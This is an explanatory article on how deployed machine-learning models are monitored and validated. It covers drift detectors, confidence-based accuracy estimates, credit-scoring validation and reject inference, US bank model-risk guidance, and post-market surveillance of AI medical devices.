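Tests of the error rate need true outcomes, and waiting for them adds to the delay. Many organisations therefore also monitor the model's inputs or outputs for drift. Raj Shekhar Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five such monitors for 30 simulated days on census records that had not changed. The population stability index, which banks often use, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 12 days with 150 records, and on none with 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of values, raised fewer than one false alarm at every size. When Singh shifted people's ages by 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of days, while a more elaborate method called maximum mean discrepancy detected almost nothing.

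Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction for the number of features greatly reduces false alarms. The detailed results don't support this, because the corrected and uncorrected tests raised the same number of false alarms at every batch size. A test at the 5% level should also raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, far more than the reported figure of about 0.2. Both versions may have used the corrected threshold.

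A monitor can correctly detect a change that hasn't made the model worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two public models on chest X-rays altered in 30 ways, such as blurring and rotation. A monitor of the models' internal representations raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and a monitor of their outputs did so in 52%. On unaltered images, both raised false alarms 3% to 7% of the time. The researchers then changed the internal representations in a way that could not affect any output. The internal monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did.

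Badea and colleagues also tried to predict how much damage each alteration did. The change in the average predicted probability predicted damage to the Brier score well. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0.) These predictions had a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for assuming average damage. For losses in AUC, however, predictions from the same signal were 63% worse than assuming average damage. The models were already weak, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the 0.75 that the researchers had required in advance. But the test with harmless internal changes gave the same result with two better models.

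A monitor can sometimes detect a change that doesn't show up in the performance figure. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 reached a hospital group in Ontario. The model's AUC, averaged over 14 conditions, stayed about the same. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change, though with a delay. The model may have been as good as ever at recognising those 14 conditions, but COVID-19 was presumably not one of them, so the AUC could not show how the model handled the new disease.

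The monitor also needed a lot of images. With samples of 4,000, it detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with samples of 500 it detected none of the increases the researchers tried. A small hospital may take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and 87 papers, still lists drift detection as a challenge and the best monitoring frequency as an open question.

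### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Another approach is to estimate the accuracy itself without outcomes. Many models attach a probability to each answer, and if those probabilities are well calibrated, their average equals the model's expected accuracy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 97% to each of 900 new answers and 60% to each of another 100. Its estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60%, or 93.3%.

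An organisation can also reweight old cases whose outcomes it knows. The hospital with more elderly patients could combine its old accuracies for the two age groups in their new proportions, 0.3 × 86% + 0.7 × 96%, and correctly get 93%. This works because only the mix of patients has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume that the relation between input and outcome has stayed the same. The new strain violates that assumption, and both methods would still estimate the hospital's accuracy at about 95%.

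Confidence can mislead even if that relation holds, because a model's confidence may be just as high on unfamiliar cases. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes that were missing from their training data, such as a new kind of animal within a familiar group. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four image collections and by 7 to 13 on the fourth, but confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. The models were right on 30% to 70% of the new subtype cases, with average confidence between 64% and 90%, so anyone relying on confidence would have thought the models were much more accurate than they were.

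Better calibration can improve estimates of a model's performance. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, because models are often overconfident about rare ones. They then combine several confidence scores, and report better estimates than earlier methods under a range of shifts. But adjustments learned from past cases can't correct for a change that first appears later.

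*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) instead uses a second model to predict the first one's errors and tracks how many large errors it predicts. When Badea and colleagues built a simplified version, their error predictors explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors. This does not test the full method, as they acknowledge, but it shows how hard the errors can be to predict. Even a small random sample of cases with true outcomes would probably guard better against a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes than any of these estimates.

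### Does a good score at home predict a good score elsewhere?

People often choose a model by its score on data from the place where it was built, expecting that score to indicate how well it will do elsewhere. Strong evidence supports a version of this expectation. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on data from somewhere else. When they plotted one score against the other, with the ends of the accuracy scale stretched, the points usually fell close to a straight line. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, the line explained 98% of the variation. Models ranging from simple classical methods to large neural networks often fell on the same line, and more training data usually just moved a model further along it.

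Something similar seems to hold for language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as likely that models with better scores on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, and removes this effect before comparing anything else.

But these results are about how models rank in the new setting, where they usually lose accuracy. An organisation with one model can't predict its new accuracy from the old unless it knows where the line runs. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) discusses a way to estimate the line without true outcomes, by measuring how often pairs of models agree in each setting. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow the same one. But if the models rely on a misleading clue, they agree more often than their accuracy would suggest, probably because they make the same mistakes.

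Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports such a reversal in an experiment with coloured digits, caused by adding enough wrong labels to training data that also contained a misleading clue.

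### Subsets where the relation reverses

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that the line can itself be a product of averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which cases from a new setting each model got right. An algorithm then searched for a subset of those cases on which models with higher accuracy at home did worse. In symbols, it chose a subset s of a fixed size to minimise

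correlation(accuracy at home, accuracy on s)

across the models. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose the settings. They calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%. The table gives the largest subset for each task with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task and new setting | Cases in the new setting | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset |
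|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Toxic comments, other groups of people | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
| Photographs, new collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Wildlife, new camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
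| Objects, drawn as sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

There is good evidence that the search algorithm did not find these reversals by luck. They held for models that had played no part in the search and, less strongly, when the models in the search and the final test had different architectures. Reasonably large random subsets of the X-rays kept a correlation of about 0.85. On the chest X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest cavity.

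The relation can reverse on 77% of the X-rays and stay strongly positive overall because correlation measures how consistently two scores move together and ignores how far they move. For example, a better model might score 79% instead of 80% on the reversed 77% of cases, and 75% instead of 60% on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy would rise from 75.4% to 78.1%, because the large gain on the smaller group outweighs the small loss on the larger one. A hospital therefore can't tell from the correlations alone how many patients the better model would harm.

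One popular summary of the study, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, overstates its findings. In it, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages describe subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, better models tend only weakly to do worse, and the best one need not come last. Her description is much closer to the truth for 30,000 of the chest X-rays, or 42%, where the correlation was −0.99.

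Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversals to misleading clues. Wrong labels could also be part of the explanation, because a better model will contradict a wrong label more often and so appear to do worse. The researchers checked the cases that models most often got wrong. In small sets of these, the correlation was usually near zero, so general difficulty is not enough to explain the reversals. That check would not rule out the possibility that two hospitals label the same kind of X-ray differently.

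The reversals also largely disappeared for general models that link images with text and weren't trained specifically for the tasks. On the same subsets, their correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, since either both settings were new to these models or both may have been in their training data.

One version of the paper's abstract says the positive correlation is "often" a product of pooling different cases, while the conference version says it "can be". The weaker wording fits the table better, because the subset where the correlation reverses covers most of the X-rays but very few of the sketches. A hospital choosing between models for a new site should probably still start with the one that scores best on data from the original site, then compare the leading candidates on the new site's patients, group by group.

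## How do banks check credit models when defaults come late and rejected applicants leave no record?

A bank may wait a year or more to find out whether a loan went bad. A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to default within a set period, often 12 to 24 months. Lenders commonly count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late.

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether borrowers will default within 12 months. For loans approved in the first quarter of 2026, the bank won't have all the outcomes until the end of March 2027. An accuracy figure published that April measures the model's predictions for borrowers approved 12 to 15 months earlier. By then, the bank has approved another four quarters of loans.

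Pooling loans of different ages can hide trouble for longer. Suppose loans last two years, and about 1% default in the first year and 4% in the second. If a lender makes the same number of loans every year, about 2.5% of its loans default annually. If its lending doubles every year, two thirds of its loans are in their first year and the default rate drops to 2%, although the borrowers are no safer. Validators, the staff who check a bank's models, therefore often follow each quarter's loans as a separate group, called a vintage.

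Banks can also look for early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks in the United States, advised banks to start measuring a model's performance very shortly after introducing it. It added that such early-warning metrics don't replace back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes over the model's full horizon.

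### Ranking, calibration and stability

To measure ranking, validators use the Gini coefficient, which is the AUC on a different scale:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Guessing gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 1. Bankers also call it the accuracy ratio, although it is not the share of correct predictions.

For calibration, they compare predicted and observed default rates in each band of scores. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans in three bands.

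| Score band | Share of loans | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% |
| Middle | 30% | 4% |
| High | 50% | 1% |

The model predicts 370 defaults, or 3.7% of the loans. If its predictions are right, its AUC on these bands is 0.74 and its Gini is 0.48.

The middle band has 3,000 loans and 120 predicted defaults. If borrowers default independently, the actual number should fall between about 99 and 141 in 19 years out of 20, so 240 defaults would be overwhelming evidence against the model. But a recession hits many borrowers at once. If the outcomes of any two borrowers have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 2,999 × 0.01), or about 5.6, and the range widens to between almost no defaults and about 237. Validators who ignore the correlation will reject good models in every mild downturn. If they allow for it, they may not be able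 to tell whether even a doubling of defaults came from a flaw in the model or from a bad year.

The third measure, the population stability index, compares the current mix of scores with the mix when the bank built the model:

index = the sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the shares of the three bands move from 20%, 30% and 50% to 30%, 30% and 40%. The low band contributes 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, the middle band nothing, and the high band −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, so the index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed a great deal. The bank would call this population stable, although its expected default rate has risen from 3.7% to 4.6%.

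Because the index doesn't use outcomes, a bank can calculate it as soon as applications arrive, but the index can't detect a rise in defaults within a band. The next table compares the three measures on the same 10,000 loans.

| | Stability index | Gini | Predicted default rate | Observed default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 | 0.48 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| More borrowers with low scores | 0.06 | 0.45 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
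| Defaults double in every band | 0 | 0.50 | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| All bands default at the same rate | 0 | 0 | 3.7% | 3.7% |

When defaults double in every band, the index stays at zero and the Gini even improves slightly. Only the comparison of default rates shows the problem, a year late. In the last row, the score is useless for telling borrowers apart, but the overall default rate matches the prediction exactly. The Gini shows that failure, as would comparing default rates band by band.

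The index's thresholds are also the same regardless of the number of applicants. Even if nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average value of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of new applicants), assuming the original sample is much larger. With ten bands, that is 0.18 for 50 applicants and 0.03 for 300, which may explain the false alarms Singh got from small batches.

With large samples, formal statistical tests can detect changes too small to harm the scorecard's predictions, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

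None of these measures takes account of how much money a default costs. Banks estimate that separately:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed

A model can rank borrowers well while the bank badly underestimates what it will lose on those who default. Accuracy leaves out this part of the expected harm. The European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) therefore has separate sections for the probability of default, the share lost after a default, and the conversion factor used to estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw.

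### The applicants a bank turned away

The bank has outcomes only for loans it approved. Nobody knows whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so the test leaves out the applicants the model rated riskiest.

To learn how rejected applicants would have repaid, Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these loans with 39,579 that Monedo had accepted in the usual way. Of the usual loans, 39% went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 66% of the random ones.

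Monedo had accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents everyone who applied, then at those acceptance rates, 73% to 84% of the people it would have rejected would have defaulted. The model was clearly useful, but Monedo could not have learned either figure from the accepted loans.

Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes, which they call reject inference. The methods differ mainly in what they assume:

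- The simplest counts every rejected applicant as a default.
- Another trains a model on the accepted loans and uses its predictions as if they were the outcomes of the rejected applicants.
- Parcelling does the same, but lets an analyst assume that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores.
- Reweighting gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected ones.
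- The Heckman model, named after the economist James Heckman, estimates the bank's decision and the borrower's repayment together, so that it can allow for unrecorded reasons that affect both.

Accepted loans can't show whether rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as accepted applicants with the same records. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records. A loan officer approves 500 of them, and 25 of those, or 5%, default. The bank could see this result whether the officer chose at random or turned down the riskier half because of something the records omit, such as a court judgment for debt. In the first case, about 5% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted too. In the second, 20% might have, which would make the rate for the whole group 12.5%.

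Data on more accepted loans would only make the estimated default rate among accepted applicants more precise. Statisticians call rejected applicants' outcomes "missing at random" if the recorded data fully explain who got a loan, and "missing not at random" if something unrecorded also played a part. Even if the outcomes are missing at random, a bank with a strict cutoff has no loans below it and must assume that the pattern above the cutoff continues. *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (2021) criticises most reject inference methods for leaving such assumptions unstated.

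In simulations, the training method that Kozodoi and colleagues developed recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by training only on accepted applicants. The Heckman model outperformed it when people overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions for a reason the model couldn't see, but did poorly when there were no overrides. A bank that doesn't know how it made its past decisions can't easily tell which method to use.

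Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with evaluation. Their method starts with a rough probability of default for each rejected applicant, for instance from the scorecard already in use. It uses these probabilities to draw a random outcome for each one, calculates the AUC for accepted and rejected applicants together, and averages the AUC over many repetitions.

| How the researchers estimated performance | Typical error in the AUC | Typical error in the bad-loan rate |
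|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.12 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted loans, reweighted | 0.13 | 3.2 points |
| Random outcomes for rejected applicants | 0.01 | 1.3 points |

An error of 0.12 in the AUC is about 0.25 in the Gini, which is enough to make a mediocre scorecard look good or the reverse. In the simulations, the new method gave more accurate estimates than the accepted loans alone, even when its starting probabilities were badly wrong, but its estimates got worse when unrecorded factors influenced who got a loan.

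Kozodoi and colleagues could tell which estimate was closest only because they had the 1,967 loans approved at random. About 1,300 of those loans went bad, so the evidence was expensive. A bank can keep the cost down by making its experimental loans small, or it can check credit records to see how rejected applicants fared with other lenders. Checking records is cheaper, but it covers only people who found another lender, and that lender may have seen something in them that the bank missed.

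### Portfolios with hardly any defaults

Banks also lend to governments, large companies and other banks, which seldom default. If none of 1,000 such borrowers has defaulted, a bank can't sensibly estimate their risk at zero. It also can't calculate a Gini, because there are no defaulters to rank against the other borrowers.

In 2005 Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche, then at Germany's central bank, proposed a cautious method for estimating default rates, which many banks have since adopted in some form. It assumes only that borrowers in a better grade are no riskier than those in a worse one. The best grade's default rate is therefore at its highest plausible level when every grade is equally risky, so the bank pools all its borrowers to estimate that upper limit. For the next grade, the bank leaves out the best grade and pools the rest, and it continues this way down to the worst grade. If there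 are no defaults, each limit follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three.

Suppose the bank has 500 borrowers in grade A, 300 in B and 200 in C, and none of them defaults in a year.

| Grade | Borrowers pooled | Default rate at 95% confidence | Default rate at 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.07% |
| B | 500 | 0.60% | 0.14% |
| C | 200 | 1.49% | 0.35% |

At 95% confidence, the three rates together imply about six defaults a year in a portfolio that had none, so the method is cautious. But a bank that chooses 50% confidence gets rates about a quarter as high, and no data can determine which level is right. The international Basel rules on bank capital don't allow banks to assume a default rate below 0.05% for most borrowers. The ECB (2019) also added principles for low-default portfolios to its guide to internal models.

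The larger difficulty is again that borrowers default together. In an extreme case, all defaults happen in one year out of ten. Each year then has a 90% chance of having no defaults, however many borrowers the bank has, and the bank would need 29 years in a row without a default to reject this possibility with 95% confidence.

Pluto and Tasche's method can allow for correlation between defaults, which raises the upper limits on default rates, but the user has to supply the size of the correlation, and a portfolio without defaults provides little evidence for estimating it. The OCC's 2011 guidance similarly warns that picking an extreme point on a distribution may not be conservative if the distribution is wrong.

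### One crash and one pause

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how badly such an estimate can fail. Before the crisis, the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top rating, AAA, to many collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of debts, often mortgage bonds. Their safest part loses money only if a large share of the pool fails at once. The agency estimated that a AAA-rated obligation had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that, according to the agency's own figures, about 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

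The agency had decades of results for its ratings of company bonds, but far fewer for these securities, and almost all of those came from years when house prices were rising. Its estimate depended on how strongly mortgage defaults in different places were linked, and the results gave little evidence of that because few borrowers defaulted anywhere while prices rose. When prices fell across the country, defaults rose nearly everywhere. Banks around the world relied on the ratings, though the models behind them were a rating agency's and not the banks' own scorecards.

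The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter *Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic. Back-tests look best in those periods, and a validator who wants to restrict a profitable model probably gets the least sympathy then.

During the pandemic, government relief distorted borrowers' credit records. In March 2020 the United States paused payments on federal student loans. Payments came due again in October 2023, but for the first year the government kept missed payments off the reports sent to credit bureaus, the companies that keep borrowers' records. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the share of student debt recorded as at least 90 days late rose from under 1% at the end of 2024 to nearly 8% three months later. Before the pandemic it had been about 11%.

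More than two million borrowers' credit scores fell by over 100 points in those three months. Until then, the scores lenders saw didn't reflect these missed payments. A validator who tested a student loan model on records from 2021 to 2024 would have found almost no late payments, and a model that correctly predicted how many borrowers would struggle without relief would have looked far too pessimistic. None of the measures above can detect this kind of error, because they all rely on the recorded outcomes being correct, so someone has to know that the government changed what lenders report.

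### What American supervisors ask of banks

For 15 years the main American text on checking bank models was the one that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued together in April 2011, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The agencies asked for three kinds of evidence:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and test how it behaves with extreme inputs.
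- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check that the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change, and compare it with other models.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare its outputs with what later happened.

The agencies wanted a range of tests for outcomes because "any individual test will have weaknesses", and gave the example that some tests are better at checking ranking and others at checking forecasts. They also asked banks to track overrides, the cases in which staff set aside a model's output. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs work. (Overrides also make reject inference harder, because they often rest on information that nobody recorded.)

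The review of conceptual soundness is perhaps the biggest improvement on a periodic accuracy figure, because it can find a fault before any loan defaults. For example, a reviewer who notices that all the data come from years of rising house prices can flag the problem before prices fall. The review also provides outside evidence, which clean results alone can't provide.

The other improvement is that somebody is responsible for acting on poor results. In what the agencies call "effective challenge", informed, objective people examine the model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve's letter adds that this depends on their incentives, competence and influence. The 2011 text also recommends that control staff have the authority to restrict a model's use. If nobody who reads a quarterly accuracy figure has that authority, the figure can fall for years without anyone restricting the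 model.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies, now joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps all three kinds of evidence as well as effective challenge. But it is shorter and leaves more to each bank:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
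| Overrides | Track and analyse them | Not mentioned |
| Early-warning metrics for long horizons | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Main audience | All banks the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside its scope |

The agencies say that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not following it, although they may still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that stem from poor model management. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

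There is a reasonable case for the looser approach. Davis Polk notes that many people found the 2011 text too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. A small bank with one stable scorecard may learn little from a full review every year, and a yearly deadline can encourage validators to fill in forms instead of looking for faults. For credit models, losing the advice on early-warning metrics seems worse than losing the deadline, because the real outcomes take so long to arrive. Careful banks will presumably keep using these metrics anyway, but outsiders seldom see banks' validation reports, so they will find it hard to tell whether less careful banks have stopped.

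SR 26-2 leaves a more serious gap for newer systems. It still covers an ordinary credit scorecard, including one based on machine learning, but not a language model that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision, or an AI agent that approves the loan. It leaves the controls for these systems to the bank's general risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, supports removing a framework that didn't fit such systems but objects to removing it without a replacement.

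In November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners that covers banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The framework's term for AI is "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, monitoring under the framework may address average performance as well as "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". The framework sets no requirements, so a bank could report only the average without violating it.

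## Does surveillance of medical AI after approval catch what accuracy figures miss?

Reports of single events, such as an emergency alert that never reached a nurse, are a large part of post-market surveillance, the collection of safety evidence on a product after it goes on sale. Regulators of medical devices rely on such reports much more than banks, which check credit models mainly by pooling the outcomes of many loans.

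### How surveillance works in the United States and Europe

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the American rules for reporting adverse events. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, and about any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

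In the European Union, manufacturers report serious incidents to national authorities. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reporting to EUDAMED, the EU's shared database, will become mandatory once its incident module is running.

If a device turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer may recall it, which can mean correcting or removing it. For software, the correction is often an update. In Europe, the manufacturer also sends users a field safety notice explaining the action it is taking, and national authorities publish these notices on their websites.

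The EU and the United States differ most in the periodic reports they require. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a safety report at least once a year for devices in the two highest of its four risk classes, and at least every two years for the class below. The report must include sales, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. It goes to regulators and certification bodies, so outsiders seldom see it. In the United States, manufacturers send the FDA annual reports on the highest-risk devices. But more than 96% of AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. Devices that take this route generally need no periodic report.

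A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve changes in advance. Its "predetermined change control plan" lists the changes it expects to make to a model, the tests each new version must pass and the risks. If the FDA agrees, the company can release those changes without applying again. (The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale.) Requiring good results on several measures and groups of patients before every release, as such a plan can, is clearly better than relying on one average. But the plan doesn't protect against changes in the patients, because it applies only when the company changes the model. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, so one yearly accuracy figure may well cover several versions.

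### A described case, but no denominator

An event report can describe what went wrong, which an average cannot. Babic and colleagues cite the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff follow patients' heart rates and alarms remotely. It had only two reports in MAUDE, but both described emergency alerts that had not reached the people meant to receive them. The platform could have scored perfectly on a test of its readings while this was happening. In another report, a heart analysis called HeartFlow wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The company investigated and found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake.

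But nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports, because

number of reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that somebody reports

and usually only the number of reports is known. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In its first three years or so, the FDA received eight reports about it. The maker added AI in 2021, and over about the next four years the FDA received at least 100, or roughly nine times as many a year. At least ten people were injured, and two of them, who had strokes, are suing.

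The rise could mean that the AI made the device more dangerous, that surgeons used it nine times as often, or that they became more willing to report problems. The company that now owns TruDi denies any link between the AI and the injuries and points out that a report shows only that the device was in use when something went wrong. The reports justify an investigation, but they can't establish whether the AI caused the injuries. The number of operations before and after the change would at least show whether heavier use explains the rise.

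### What the databases contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63%. They also state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their own table doesn't support the 98% figure. It groups the reports by type of device, and the top four types account for 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices can account for more than that. The concentration is still striking, but it doesn't show that the two products are bad, because their makers may simply be more conscientious about reporting.

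Many of the reports are hard to use. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. Other reports about the monitor listed users' mistakes as the cause, such as using an expired test strip.

More recent counts show the same pattern. Reuters found 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 266 reports in which 16% described harm and 4% near misses, and notes that nobody has yet estimated AI-related harm with a proper denominator.

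Adverse event reports and safety notices miss many of the problems that lead to recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries, where they found 179 notices about 39 of the devices. For 826 of the 903 devices, they found nothing in either source. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, and 22 of those were among the 826, so someone watching only these two sources would have had no warning about half of the recalled devices.

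Devices that appeared in both sources had the highest recall rate, 8 of 16. This is partly circular as evidence that the reports predict recalls, since a manufacturer often issues a safety notice because it is already correcting a device.

The most commonly reported problem with recalled devices was that staff had not used them as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with this problem, compared with 31 of the other 872. This is an advantage of surveillance, because testing the software alone can't reveal that people use it wrongly. Ren and colleagues put more emphasis on a link between recalls and missing information about clinical studies. After they adjusted for other factors, devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with a published study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no link.

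AI devices may be recalled less often than other devices, but sooner after authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. A research letter cited by Reuters found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation, about twice the usual share. This could be because AI devices fail early, or because many are still too new for later faults to have come to light.

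### Why a wrong prediction seldom counts as a fault

Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Even with a perfectly calibrated device, one in five patients given that score would be healthy, so the single case isn't evidence of a fault. Babic and colleagues then imagine a device that gives 80% to each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 have the disease. That device is badly miscalibrated, but each of the 70 wrong predictions looks like bad luck, so a doctor would have no reason to report it as a malfunction. A simple comparison of predicted and observed rates across many patients would reveal the problem immediately, so it detects this kind of failure much better than event reports do.

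The same is true of a model that gradually gets worse or does badly on one group of patients. Neither problem is an event that happens to a particular person on a particular day. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI, which makes the relevant reports hard to find.

Manufacturers may also regard some errors as part of normal performance. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors that are implanted under the skin, warns in its product literature that its AI can misclassify abnormal rhythms. Reuters found at least 16 reports that these monitors had missed an abnormal rhythm or a pause. After reviewing them, Medtronic concluded that the device had missed only one, and attributed some of the others to the way the data were displayed. Nobody has to report that a tool is useless,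 either. If doctors find a model's advice unhelpful, they will probably ignore it, and the FDA will never hear about it.

### How a useful model spoils its own record

Averages can mislead in another way in hospitals, because staff act on the model's predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed how this can make a harmful model look accurate. It can also make a helpful model look bad, because when staff successfully treat the patients it flags, the predicted event doesn't happen and the correct warning is counted as a false alarm.

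Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will collapse. Of 10,000 patients, 100 would collapse without extra care. The model flags 80 of them, along with 480 who would not collapse. The next table shows what the hospital would record if staff ignored the flags, and if they treated every flagged patient and prevented either three quarters or all of the collapses in that group.

| | Staff ignore the flags | Treatment prevents three quarters | Treatment prevents all |
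|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses among flagged patients | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Collapses among other patients | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

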